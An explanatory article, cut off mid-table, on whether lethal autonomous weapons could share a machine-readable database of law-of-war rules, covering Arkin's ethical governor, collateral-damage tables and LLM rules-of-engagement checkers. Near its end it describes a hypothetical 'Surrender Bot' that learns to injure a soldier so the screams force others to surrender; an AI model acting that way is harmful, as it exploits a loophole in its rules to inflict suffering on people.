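# A shared database of moral and legal rules for lethal autonomous weapons: could it work, and what stands in the way?

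## What would a shared rule set for autonomous weapons be?

A shared rule set for autonomous weapons would be a single collection of machine-readable rules taken from the law of war and military orders. States would agree on the rules and load them into every weapon that picks its own targets, and a central body would maintain the collection. Nothing like this exists, but roboticists, lawyers and philosophers have been working on pieces of it since about 2007, mostly in separate literatures and for different reasons.

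Suppose an armed drone is patrolling a road behind enemy lines, with no link to an operator, and its sensors detect four army trucks parked along the wall of a hospital. It would attack them in an open field, but here the blast might bring down part of a ward. Its software needs a rule for whether to fire, wait or fly on. The rule might set a minimum distance from hospitals, limit expected civilian deaths, or order the drone to ignore parked vehicles. At present, the drone's owner or manufacturer decides what the rule should be, and the enemy's drones may well follow a different one.

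### Which weapons it would cover

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, describes how this works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signature, and it strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the outline and radar return of a certain tank. The person who activated it therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, where or when. An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, so even a landmine qualifies. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that a remotely operated drone may not qualify,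 because a human operator may still make every decision about targets and force.

This wording is common but not universal. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call it the "standard view", shared by the US Defense Department, the ICRC and many campaigners, and object that it is far too broad, covering weapons from missile interceptors to mines. In 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the diplomatic body that works on these weapons, settled on a similar description of lethal autonomous weapons, but added that the attack results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think that is still too broad, since debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. Britain used a narrower definition for a time. In 2017 its defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and could then say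 it had no fully autonomous weapons.

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons must be loaded with the shared rules. A wide definition includes pressure-triggered mines, which have nothing to load rules into. A definition as narrow as the British one would let a state exempt most of its arsenal.

A shared rule set would make little difference to most of the autonomous weapons now in service. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, 2011) lists the Phalanx gun on American warships, which automatically searches for, tracks and engages incoming threats, and the Patriot anti-aircraft batteries. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who watches and can step in. A warship will also still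 be a military target an hour after the weapon is activated.

People are different because their legal protection can change with their actions. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while taking part, and a soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands gains it immediately. A weapon that chose among people would have to track these changes through its sensors. The ICRC doubts that any weapon can do so reliably and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The drone at the hospital is an intermediate case because the trucks are easy to judge but everything around them is hard.

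### The law and the orders

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules are public and apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Most of the modern rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, which the United States signed but never ratified. Many of the same rules are also customary law, which arises from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Customary law can bind states that did not join the treaty.

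Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Army trucks normally meet this test, but a working hospital does not. If there is doubt about a building that normally serves civilians, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is civilian.

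Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Speculative gains don't count as an advantage. The attacker must weigh the two before the attack, based on what is reasonably foreseeable. In the ICRC's reading, that includes knock-on effects, such as the deaths of patients after a strike cuts a hospital's power. The same expected damage to a hospital wall could be excessive if the target is four trucks full of blankets, but not if it is four trucks with rockets ready to launch.

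Precautions are all the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and avoid or reduce civilian harm. They include choosing a smaller warhead or a better moment, warning civilians where circumstances permit, and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both military and humanitarian needs. If the trucks are likely to drive off within the hour and the drone has fuel, waiting is an obvious precaution.

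Fighters are hors de combat (French for "out of the fight") when they have surrendered, been captured, or become too wounded or sick to fight. Attacking them is unlawful. If the drivers climb out and surrender, the drone may not fire at them, even though they were lawful targets a minute earlier.

Rules of engagement (ROE) are a state's or alliance's own orders on when its forces may use force, and they apply in addition to the law. They may be stricter than IHL but not looser. A commander might forbid any strike within 500 metres of a hospital throughout a campaign, including strikes that IHL would allow, because the government wants to keep the local population on its side. The distance may be different for the next mission. States usually keep the details secret because an enemy who knows when a drone must hold its fire can deliberately create those conditions.

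Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy, thought that rules of engagement (ROE) would pose no special ethical problem for robots as long as the orders complied with the law of war. Programmers would load the ROE for each mission. An order that might not comply, in their example, is permission to attack across the border of a country with which one is not at war. But they were writing about one country's robots. When several states must share the rules, the secrecy of ROE and the speed at which they change become serious obstacles.

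### What it would need

A working scheme would need five things, and each is a separate job.

1. Agreed content. States would have to settle what the rules are, including points that the law leaves open. The ICRC notes that Canada and the United States take a white flag to mean a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it to mean surrender. Human soldiers can muddle through that disagreement. A common program needs one answer.
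2. A machine-readable form. Each rule has to become a constraint, a stored rule that forbids or requires an action under stated conditions, and the conditions have to be ones that the weapon can test. "Do not damage the hospital" turns into a position on a map, a blast radius and an estimate of error. The result is a translation of the law and not the law itself, which binds people. Additional Protocol I addresses some precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in the ICRC's view these people cannot hand their legal judgement to a machine.
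3. An authority to maintain it. Somebody must hold the master copy, correct mistakes, handle proposals for change and say which version is in force.
4. A way to deliver changes. A new version has to reach weapons in depots, on ships and perhaps in flight, in armies that may be at war with each other, without opening a door for hackers.
5. A way to check that weapons obey it. A state whose hospital lies under the drone's flight path needs some reason to believe that the drone runs the agreed rules and not a private edit of them.

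The elements are of little use on their own. Agreed rules without any check amount to a code of conduct, and every military can already write its own machine-readable rules without agreeing on their content with others.

### Where the pieces came from

The machine-readable form has the longest history. In 2006 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a project on robot ethics to the US Army Research Office and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The project spent its first year on a survey of what soldiers, roboticists and policymakers thought of lethal robots, its second on a design and its third on a prototype. Arkin described the design in a 117-page technical report in 2007. The core idea was to store the law of war and the rules of engagement as constraints and have a separate component, the ethical governor,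 block any lethal action that violated one. *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) reproduces part of the report's summary, in which Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". Arkin was designing a robot for one army, so he did not address who else would have to agree to the constraints.

In 2011, Marchant and colleagues, a group of eleven that included Arkin, called for a national and international discussion of how to govern lethal robots before anyone deployed them. They reviewed existing arms treaties and listed the activities that such treaties restrict: acquiring, developing, testing, deploying, transferring and using a weapon. All of these restrictions apply to what states do with a weapon rather than to the rules programmed into it.

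Marchant and colleagues doubted that a formal treaty was practicable in the short term, so they also looked at softer tools, such as codes of conduct and regular meetings of officials. Of these tools, a framework convention is the closest to an authority that maintains a shared rule set. States sign an agreement that has almost no content but sets up an annual meeting, perhaps a small secretariat and technical committees, and a procedure for adding binding protocols later. The ozone treaties developed this way. They stated that they were not recommending any particular option.

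The philosopher Don Howard comes closest to calling for common content in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, adapted from a November 2022 article. Howard considers a ban on autonomous weapons politically hopeless and would instead build on an existing duty. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which by Howard's count 174 states have ratified, requires each state to carry out a legal review, its own check that a new weapon can be used lawfully. These reviews lack a common standard, and Howard would have the GGE write one. It would specify in detail what a weapon must be able to do to count as compliant, and each state would certify its own weapons after realistic tests.

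The specifications would vary with the weapon's task. The British Brimstone missile, released over a fixed area, needs only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles, whereas a robot sentry at a checkpoint must make much finer distinctions. Other specifications would cover judging proportionality, recognising a fighter who is hors de combat and spotting a red cross on a roof.

This content is shared, but it is a standard for how weapons perform. Two weapons could meet it while running entirely different software, and one of them might contain no written rules at all. Howard would welcome that up to a point, because he thinks no list of rules can cover every contingency and wants to supplement Arkin's approach with machines that learn moral habits. A shared rule set in the full sense would require more than Howard does, since every weapon would have to carry the same rules.

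No state appears to have formally proposed the whole scheme, a common file of rules for the weapons themselves. States discuss these weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Before its November 2026 review conference, campaigners were asking for a different kind of measure, a protocol of prohibitions and controls, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out. The conference agreed on two more years of work towards an instrument whose legal force is undecided, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

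### How far the rules would go

"A shared rule set" can mean at least three proposals of very different ambition, and an argument against one often misses the others.

The most modest option is a common legal minimum. States would share only the constraints that express IHL, and each would add its own ROE on top. If L is the set of attacks that the common rules allow and R is the set that a state's own orders allow, the weapon may carry out only attacks in both, L ∩ R. National orders can therefore restrict what the weapon may do but never expand it, which is how ROE are supposed to relate to the law. Arkin's design already stores the two separately. States could also keep their ROE secret, because outsiders would need to inspect L but not R. At the hospital, both sides' drones would apply the same test for excessive harm, and one side's might also be under orders to stay 500 metres away.

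A full common code would put the ROE into the shared part too, so that every drone kept the same distance. Allies can manage something like this for a joint operation. Between adversaries it is hard to see the attraction. Each would be publishing the exact conditions under which its weapons hold fire, and would lose the freedom to tighten or relax its orders as a campaign went on. (A legal minimum has a milder case of the same trouble. As soon as it contains a fixed number of metres, somebody will park trucks just inside it.)

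The most ambitious version would add moral rules that go beyond what the law demands. One candidate is the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that soldiers must not only avoid intending harm to civilians but also try to reduce the danger to them, even at greater risk to themselves. Arkin adopted the principle for robots, and Lin and colleagues think it might suit them because a machine need not put its own survival first. Under such a rule, the drone might have to fly low over the hospital for a better look, even if it could be shot down. Lin and colleagues admit that the principle gives no clear answer to questions such as how low the drone should fly or what odds of losing it are acceptable.

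Agreement would also be harder to reach on a code that goes further than existing treaties. When critics object that nobody agrees on which morality to program, Howard replies that for weapons a consensus already exists in the treaties that countries as different as Saudi Arabia and the United States have ratified. That is a fair defense of a legal minimum, but it doesn't support adding rules that those treaties don't contain.

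## How would a weapon check an attack against stored rules?

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor sits between the program that picks targets and the weapons, and it allows or cancels each attack that the program proposes. Arkin named it after the governor that kept James Watt's steam engine running within safe limits. His group at Georgia Tech had a prototype working in simulation by 2009. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), researchers generally credit it as the first working example of ethical reasoning by machine.

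*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), a final report to the US Army, recommended the governor along with three other parts. These would build limits into the robot's ordinary behaviour, adjust that behaviour after an unethical act, and advise operators of their responsibility before a mission. The governor is the natural place to load a shared rule set because it is the part that checks an attack at the moment it happens.

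### What a stored rule looks like

Each constraint is a short record. The example that Arkin's group printed protects cultural property:

| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition, or obligation to fire | Prohibition |
| Origin | Law of war or rules of engagement (ROE) | Laws of war |
| Active flag | Whether the rule applies on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short name | Cultural proximity prohibition |
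| Full description | The rule in words | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | A category for sorting, such as proportionality | Not shown |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means identified with enough certainty. If both halves of the logical form are true, the drone is not allowed to fire. The descriptions let an operator read why the governor stopped an attack, and the check does not use them.

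The full description forbids attacking a museum, while the logical form forbids attacking an identified target *near* a museum. The law does not forbid that outright, but an attacker would have to weigh the likely damage to the building. The coded version is more cautious, which may be a good thing, but a programmer chose it. Somebody also has to decide how many metres count as "near".

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the law of war, which applies on every mission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, including any obligations to fire. Changing the long-term memory takes two-key permission, so no one can do it alone.

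### From a proposed attack to permission

The governor goes through the same steps each time the targeting software proposes an attack.

1. It turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. It checks how sure the drone is of the target. The perception system gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a certainty λ. If λ is below a threshold τ, which people set before the mission, the drone may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
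3. It tests every active prohibition. One true prohibition is enough to block the attack.
4. It tests the obligations to fire. At least one must be true.
5. It searches for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm.

With prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and obligations O₁ to Oₘ, the first four steps allow an attack only if

λ ≥ τ, and (not F₁ and … and not Fₙ), and (O₁ or … or Oₘ).

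The obligations in step 4 come from the ROE, for example "enemy convoys must be engaged", because international humanitarian law (IHL) forbids many attacks but doesn't order any. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone isn't enough, because a commander should have accepted in advance every reason the robot has to kill. Their software makes the operator read and tick off each obligation before launch, then type a name to accept responsibility. The drone doesn't attack a lawful target unless an obligation covers it.

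*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) encodes a contract for a robot armed with a taser. Its rules permit the robot to use the taser but never require it to. The rules gave the right output in all five test scenarios, but the original tests for three of those scenarios were badly written and wrongly reported failure. A faulty test could also pass a bad rule, so people would need to check a shared rule set's tests as well as its rules.

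Step 5 begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. The software tries each release position that would work, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" at the rest from casualties and damage to buildings. It keeps the position with the lowest figure and compares the result with this table:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
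|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is too high for the target's level, the software moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no available weapon passes, the drone doesn't fire. Arkin's group made up the values in the table for the demonstration.

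As printed, the algorithm stops searching at the first weapon that passes. It therefore finds the least harmful position for that weapon but doesn't check whether a smaller weapon would have harmed fewer people, which the duty of precautions requires attackers to consider.

People can also override the governor. One operator can stop a permitted attack instantly. Releasing a forbidden one takes coded authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, after the operator has read and acknowledged each rule that the attack would break. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override for forbidden attacks, so that the system can err only by not firing. A shared prohibition gives other states little assurance if any two officers in one army can lift it.

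### Two simulated missions

Arkin's group tested the prototype on a simulated drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. They set the targeting software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop, and rated the targets at level 2 in the table.

In one mission, the drone finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside the kill zone and the drone has identified them, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The prohibition in the first table therefore applies, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule was responsible. The mission re-enacts a case the Associated Press reported in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor's output matched the military's decision, but its designers knew that decision before they wrote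 the rule.

In the other mission, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to the west, a full apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition applies at first, and the ROE require convoys to be engaged, so the search for a release point begins. It rejects points where the GBU-12 would damage the hospital or the apartment building, and eventually finds one that spares both. The people in the taxi may still die, which the table allows at this level.

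The result for the taxi depends heavily on the invented weapon statistics. The GBU-12 bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and could kill civilians within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres). A Hellfire had only a 20% chance but could kill civilians only within 20 feet. The Hellfire might well have spared the taxi, but the search did not try it because the bomb had already passed the check.

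The simulation supplied the fact that the people in the cemetery were fighters, so the demonstration did not test perception. Arkin's group called accurate identification a major assumption of the research, though they believed it would eventually be possible. Neither mission included an enemy trying to deceive the drone. Arkin and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept and did not intend its constraints for use in battle. The two missions show only that software can apply a clear rule to correct facts and explain which rule it applied.

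### Rules in the orders, or in a key

Don Brutzman's group at the Naval Postgraduate School in California puts the limits into the mission order. *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017) proposes orders that both people and robots can read and that include no-fly zones, time limits and required permissions. The operator divides the mission into phases. Each phase ends in success, failure or an exception, and each ending leads to a specified next phase. An exception occurs, for example, when the robot would have to break a limit to continue.

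The group arrived at this simple structure by working on robot submarines. In the 1990s, the researchers programmed their first, Phoenix, to imitate a submarine commander's reasoning in formal logic, but found that they could not, in general, prove such missions correct. For its successor, Aries, they used a finite flow chart and checked every possible outcome. *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* (Brutzman, Blais and Wu, 2020), a study funded by the arms maker Raytheon, adds software that searches the orders for contradictions and missing steps before launch. One accountable person should then be able to understand and approve the whole order.

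In their hardest scenario, an enemy makes a hospital ship emit a warship's electronic signals. In the first version, a robot swarm reacts directly to the signals and attacks the ship, which is a war crime. In the second, the swarm's orders require it to classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, using other information as well as the signals. The orders also require a human to confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. This time the swarm holds its fire, reports the threat and searches for the real enemy.

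The human deserves much of the credit in that scenario, and a weapon that waits for a human's approval isn't autonomous in the sense used here. Brutzman and colleagues also let commanders give authorisation in advance. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, develops that idea into an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients specify their future medical care. Before deployment, commanders would work through possible decisions in simulations slowed down or sped up to a human pace, and approve limits. Devitt does not say what the limits should be.

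Musandu (2014) objects to the governor itself because it checks attacks that the weapon has already chosen, and with too few or badly chosen constraints it could block many lawful ones. Musandu proposes that the weapon build a "codified key" each time it senses a target, with segments including the time, the target's characteristics, whether it is hostile, friendly or neutral, whether it is a combatant, and what else is nearby. The weapon applies fourteen switching rules to this key. One permits a pre-programmed attack, another forbids attacks that violate the law or the ROE, and another tracks a surrendering target without firing. A further rule aborts a strike if a missile in flight detects that the "man planting a roadside bomb" is a toddler playing marbles. When the key triggers two rules at once, the weapon waits for a new key.

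Musandu's design differs less from Arkin's than Musandu suggests, since both weapons hold fire until their checks are complete. Musandu would not let a weapon start an attack on the basis of unsupervised learning, but one switching rule lets it attack after learning from observation that a target is hostile. Musandu wrote no code and ran no test. The proposal is still interesting for a shared rule set because Musandu wanted an open, international format that weapons could exchange with one another. Weapons could share the format even though Musandu let each owner's ethics and "worldview" set the activation rules.

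### Language models and the newest checks

In all these designs, somebody has to turn the rules into conditions that a program can test, but a language model can take the rules in plain English. *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026) gives its models ten rules of engagement (ROE) for guarding a checkpoint, each with a number and a priority. One forbids lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. Another limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects noncombatants are present, and under a third, an operator's instructions can't override the ROE. A second model, JudgeLLM, checks the decisions against the rules.

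This saves a great deal of translation, but the difficult part, deciding what "hostile intent" means, is left to a model during the mission. With Arkin's governor, a programmer must define the term beforehand. Two armies could load identically worded rules and get different decisions because their models interpret them differently. JudgeLLM is also a language model, so it doesn't remove this problem.

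*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos et al., 2026) puts conventional rule-checking software around a language model. The agents it tests do staff work, such as turning text into taskings that respect secrecy and sharing rules, under obligations that include rules of engagement and targeting law. The problem it measured occurred in most simulated missions without the checker and in none with it. After a refusal, the agent still reached a compliant outcome about four times in five. These results are encouraging for the idea of a separate checker, though these agents handle messages rather than weapons.

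Two other recent designs deal with who may approve force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal interlock" that applies ROE and the commander's intent before a system acts. For selected kinds of engagement, several officers would each have a separate interlock, and all of them would have to allow the attack. This resembles Arkin's two-key idea but applies it to ordinary attacks as well as overrides. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. *Policy Cards* (2025) offers a machine-readable format that can hold the ROE of several countries, and tests it on an assistant that plans drone missions for a coalition. The format suits a shared rule set, but the example card prohibits autonomous attacks and sends every target designation to a human, so it doesn't test the format on the attack decisions that a shared rule set for autonomous weapons would have to govern.

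The largest effort to measure whether weapons follow rules is *ASIMOV*, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. It builds benchmarks, not weapons or their software. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, and the programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) probably reports one of the programme's results. The paper acknowledges DARPA funding without naming ASIMOV, but the team includes staff from Kitware, an ASIMOV contractor, and from Duality AI, a simulation company that announced work on the programme in a press release (Duality AI, 2025). The team tested a simulated drone that searched for military assets, such as a mobile radar, in 215 set-ups that varied the number of civilians and how close they were. The drone was good at telling military targets from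 civilians and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy set-ups, and the team concluded that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be.

This is almost the reverse of Arkin's demonstration, which had rules and assumed that perception worked. The drone's perception worked well in simulation, but the conditions Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concerned only how sure the drone was of what it had found. The system lacked a component like a governor with a rule about bystanders.

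The benchmark scores a drone on a group of tasks by the difficulty of the easiest task it passed. It ignores failed tasks, so failing an easy task can raise the score. In the team's worked example, a drone scores 30 when it passes every task, then 50 when it fails the easiest one on its second run. Only a separate confidence figure shows the failure, falling from 100% to 66%. If states ever compared weapons this way, they would have to publish both numbers.

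Combining several measures of harm is also difficult. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass of the University of New South Wales, which also has an ASIMOV contract, assume that somebody has already found acceptable measures and ask how a simulation should weight them without human input. They propose giving more weight to measures that vary more. If casualties are high in every scenario, they get less weight because they do little to distinguish the options. This may be a sensible way to sort simulations before a commander makes the choice, as they intend, but it would be an alarming way to set a limit inside a weapon.

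### Which parts would states share?

In Arkin's design, a common legal minimum would replace only the long-term memory, and each state's ROE would stay in short-term memory.

But two weapons using the common long-term memory could still behave very differently. Suppose two states send identical drones against the four trucks parked by the hospital, and the best available shot would spare the hospital but cause medium collateral damage. One state requires 95% certainty about the target and rates the trucks at level 2, while the other requires 60% and rates them at level 3. The first drone holds its fire, but the second may attack even if it is only 70% sure that the trucks are military, and neither would violate a stored prohibition.

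In the examples his group published, Arkin's long-term memory mostly contains rules protecting particular places and objects. Much of the duty of distinction is implemented in the certainty threshold, and proportionality is implemented in the table. If states share only the long-term memory, they leave these two central duties of IHL to national settings.

States could also agree on a minimum certainty threshold and a maximum level of harm for each row of the table, with every state free to be stricter. The threshold would need a common test, because 90% certainty from one manufacturer's sensors may mean more mistakes than 90% from another's. The table would need numbers, or at least definitions, in place of "low" and "medium". And states would have to agree on how to rate targets. Otherwise, a government could load the common table unchanged and rate every target at level 5, where the table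 permits any amount of collateral damage. Musandu thought military necessity should not be coded at all and left it to the person who deploys the weapon.

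## Which laws of war can be turned into code?

A law of war is fairly easy to code when lawyers can make the judgements before the mission, leaving the weapon only to measure something or look it up. A ban on a type of ammunition is one such rule. The ban on "excessive" civilian harm is harder because somebody has to judge each attack afresh, and the treaty gives no figure for what counts as excessive. Few targeting rules are fully codifiable, meaning that they can be followed without further judgement. The table lists rules roughly from the easiest to code to the hardest.

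| Rule | What the weapon has to establish | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons | Which munition it is carrying | Very little |
| Protected places | Where the target is on a map | How close is too close |
| Attacks on military equipment | Whether the object is, say, a tank | How sure the attacker must be |
| Surrender and wounds | Whether a person has given up or can't fight | Which signs count |
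| Civilians who join the fighting | What a person is doing, and for whom | How to tell intent from behaviour |
| Feasible precautions | What else the attacker could do | How much cost or risk is too much |
| Proportionality | Expected harm and expected advantage | A scale for each, and a limit |

### Banned weapons and mapped places

Some weapons treaties are already written like technical specifications. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter small explosive charges. The ICRC notes that it exempts those with fewer than ten charges if they meet certain conditions, for instance that each charge detects and engages a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. The negotiating states chose the limit of ten. An armourer can record in a file whether a munition qualifies for the exemption, and the drone's software only has to read the file.

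Other treaties restrict a weapon only in certain surroundings. One protocol limits the use of incendiary weapons within a concentration of civilians. A munition's design determines whether it is incendiary, but a market square may hold a concentration of civilians at some times of day and not at others.

Software can measure the distance to a hospital's coordinates, but a map alone isn't enough to decide whether an attack is lawful, because the law protects most civilian buildings only while they remain civilian. The ICRC mentions a hotel where troops are staying and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, both of which can become lawful targets. A rule that never allows an attack on a mapped hotel is therefore stricter than the law. States may well accept such a rule, because at worst it makes them forgo a lawful target. A stored list of buildings that may always be attacked would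 be more dangerous, because it would still allow an attack on the hotel after the troops had left and the building was protected again.

Tanks, fighter jets, military radars and warships are simpler because they are military objectives by nature, wherever they are. The ICRC wants a treaty that limits autonomous weapons to such targets. In the 2019 article *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller, a US Marine officer, imagines an unmanned submarine that hunts enemy submarines. Its software uses intercepted signals, sound and the way a contact manoeuvres to calculate the percentage likelihood that the contact is an enemy submarine, and it attacks if the figure exceeds a cutoff that people have set. Fixed rules can stop it from attacking in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel. Few civilians travel at that depth, so the software has little to confuse with the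 target. Schuller argues that a weapon's ability to comply with the law depends partly on whether its designers can express its goals as numbers, which they can do for the submarine.

The case of the trucks at the hospital is harder to turn into code. The ICRC warns that a weapon meant to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

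### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

The rule against attacking people who are hors de combat takes one line of code that forbids firing on anyone who has surrendered or can't fight. The difficulty is in telling whether either condition is met. There is no agreed list of ways to surrender. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to shoulder a rifle and shoot, once a sensor has reduced both to a few measurements. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently or move towards the enemy to get medical help.

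Civilians who join the fighting pose a problem that better sensors wouldn't solve. The ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, sets three conditions for losing protection from attack. The act must threaten enough harm, cause that harm directly, and have a "belligerent nexus", meaning roughly that it supports one side against the other. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, observes that an outsider can see the harm and its cause but has to infer the nexus from the person's apparent intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base, an act that would look the same on a perfect video whatever the motive. The law still protects a thief who is out for personal gain, but if the thief is stealing for the enemy, soldiers may attack them during the theft.

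Vestner expects armies to handle this by defining typical scenarios in advance and treating anyone who fits one as a fighter. This would resemble the existing practice of "signature strikes", in which forces attack people whose activities match a profile without knowing who they are. If weapons theft were one of the scenarios, the software would treat everyone who stole weapons as a fighter. Such a rule would be easy to code and test, but weapons following it would kill some people whom the law protects from attack.

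For wounded soldiers, Vestner points to two conditions that are easier to observe: the person needs medical help and isn't committing a hostile act. Vestner also cites trials in identifying people who surrender as a sign that the technical problems can be solved. Whether someone can write the rule is a separate question from how often machines identify these people correctly.

A weapon's identification of what it detects will also often be uncertain. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt but doesn't define how much doubt is enough. Vestner thinks armies would have to define doubt as a percentage, for instance by requiring 80% certainty, and argues that the required certainty can't be lower than 50%. That percentage is the threshold τ in Arkin's governor. If the software's percentages are accurate, about one in five of the attacks that only just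 clear an 80% threshold will be mistakes, and somebody has to decide whether that error rate is acceptable.

Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, report on a workshop where 27 legal experts discussed this rule, among others. Most or all of them agreed that programmers might be able to encode doubt, but that the code should only be a fail-safe on top of a human evaluation. After a drone loses contact with its operator, the operator can't update that evaluation, so the fail-safe is the only check left on new doubts.

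### "Feasible" and "unnecessary"

Some rules would remain hard to code even if a weapon knew every fact. The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would do with the information available, and two reasonable commanders may do different things.

The duty to take "feasible" precautions is one of these. Vestner suggests that software could estimate each precaution's chance of preventing civilian harm and weigh it against the military disadvantage, such as the loss of surprise. If the chance were below a preset figure, say 20%, and the disadvantage were large, the software could class the precaution as not feasible. But the ICRC argues that attackers must also consider what they could have done with a different weapon. If a slower, human-operated weapon would have left time to warn civilians, the law may require the attacker to use it. A drone can't run that check in flight, because the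 choice between weapons has to be made before launch.

Schuller's hardest case concerns the ban on causing enemy soldiers unnecessary suffering. He imagines "Surrender Bot", a robot with a powerful laser that learns how to use it to make enemy soldiers give up. Its programming forbids it to attack anyone who is wounded or has surrendered, but it learns to injure one soldier so that the screams persuade the others to surrender.

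To code the rule against unnecessary suffering, designers could list forbidden injuries, but any injury they forgot to include would be allowed, since the robot has no sense of decency. They could also restrict the robot to killing instantly or holding its fire. This is easy to code, but such a robot might kill more soldiers than one that could also wound. Schuller thinks unnecessary suffering is harder to quantify than proportionality, because there is no established benchmark to weigh an enemy soldier's pain against.

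### Proportionality as a fraction

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) turns three targeting duties into formulas. It first identifies where each duty applies in the targeting cycle, the steps that US and NATO commanders follow from setting goals to assessing results. Each option, a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery, then gets a number MA for its military advantage and a number IH for its incidental harm.

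- **Choice of target.** If two targets offer a similar advantage, attack the one that endangers civilians less: if MAₓ ≈ MAᵧ and IHₓ < IHᵧ, select x, else select y.
- **Proportionality.** An option is lawful if IH / MA ≤ p, where p is the highest acceptable ratio of harm to advantage.
- **Minimisation.** Select the option with the lowest IH / MA.

Suppose the expected harm from bombing the trucks scores 4, and p is 0.5. One officer believes the trucks carry rockets for tomorrow's offensive and rates the advantage at 10. The ratio is 4 / 10 = 0.4, so the attack is lawful. Another officer thinks the offensive will go ahead without them and rates the advantage at 6. The ratio is now 4 / 6, or about 0.67, and the same attack is unlawful. A different p can change the answer again:

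| Officer's rating of the advantage | Ratio | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | Unlawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 6 | 0.67 | Unlawful | Unlawful | Lawful |

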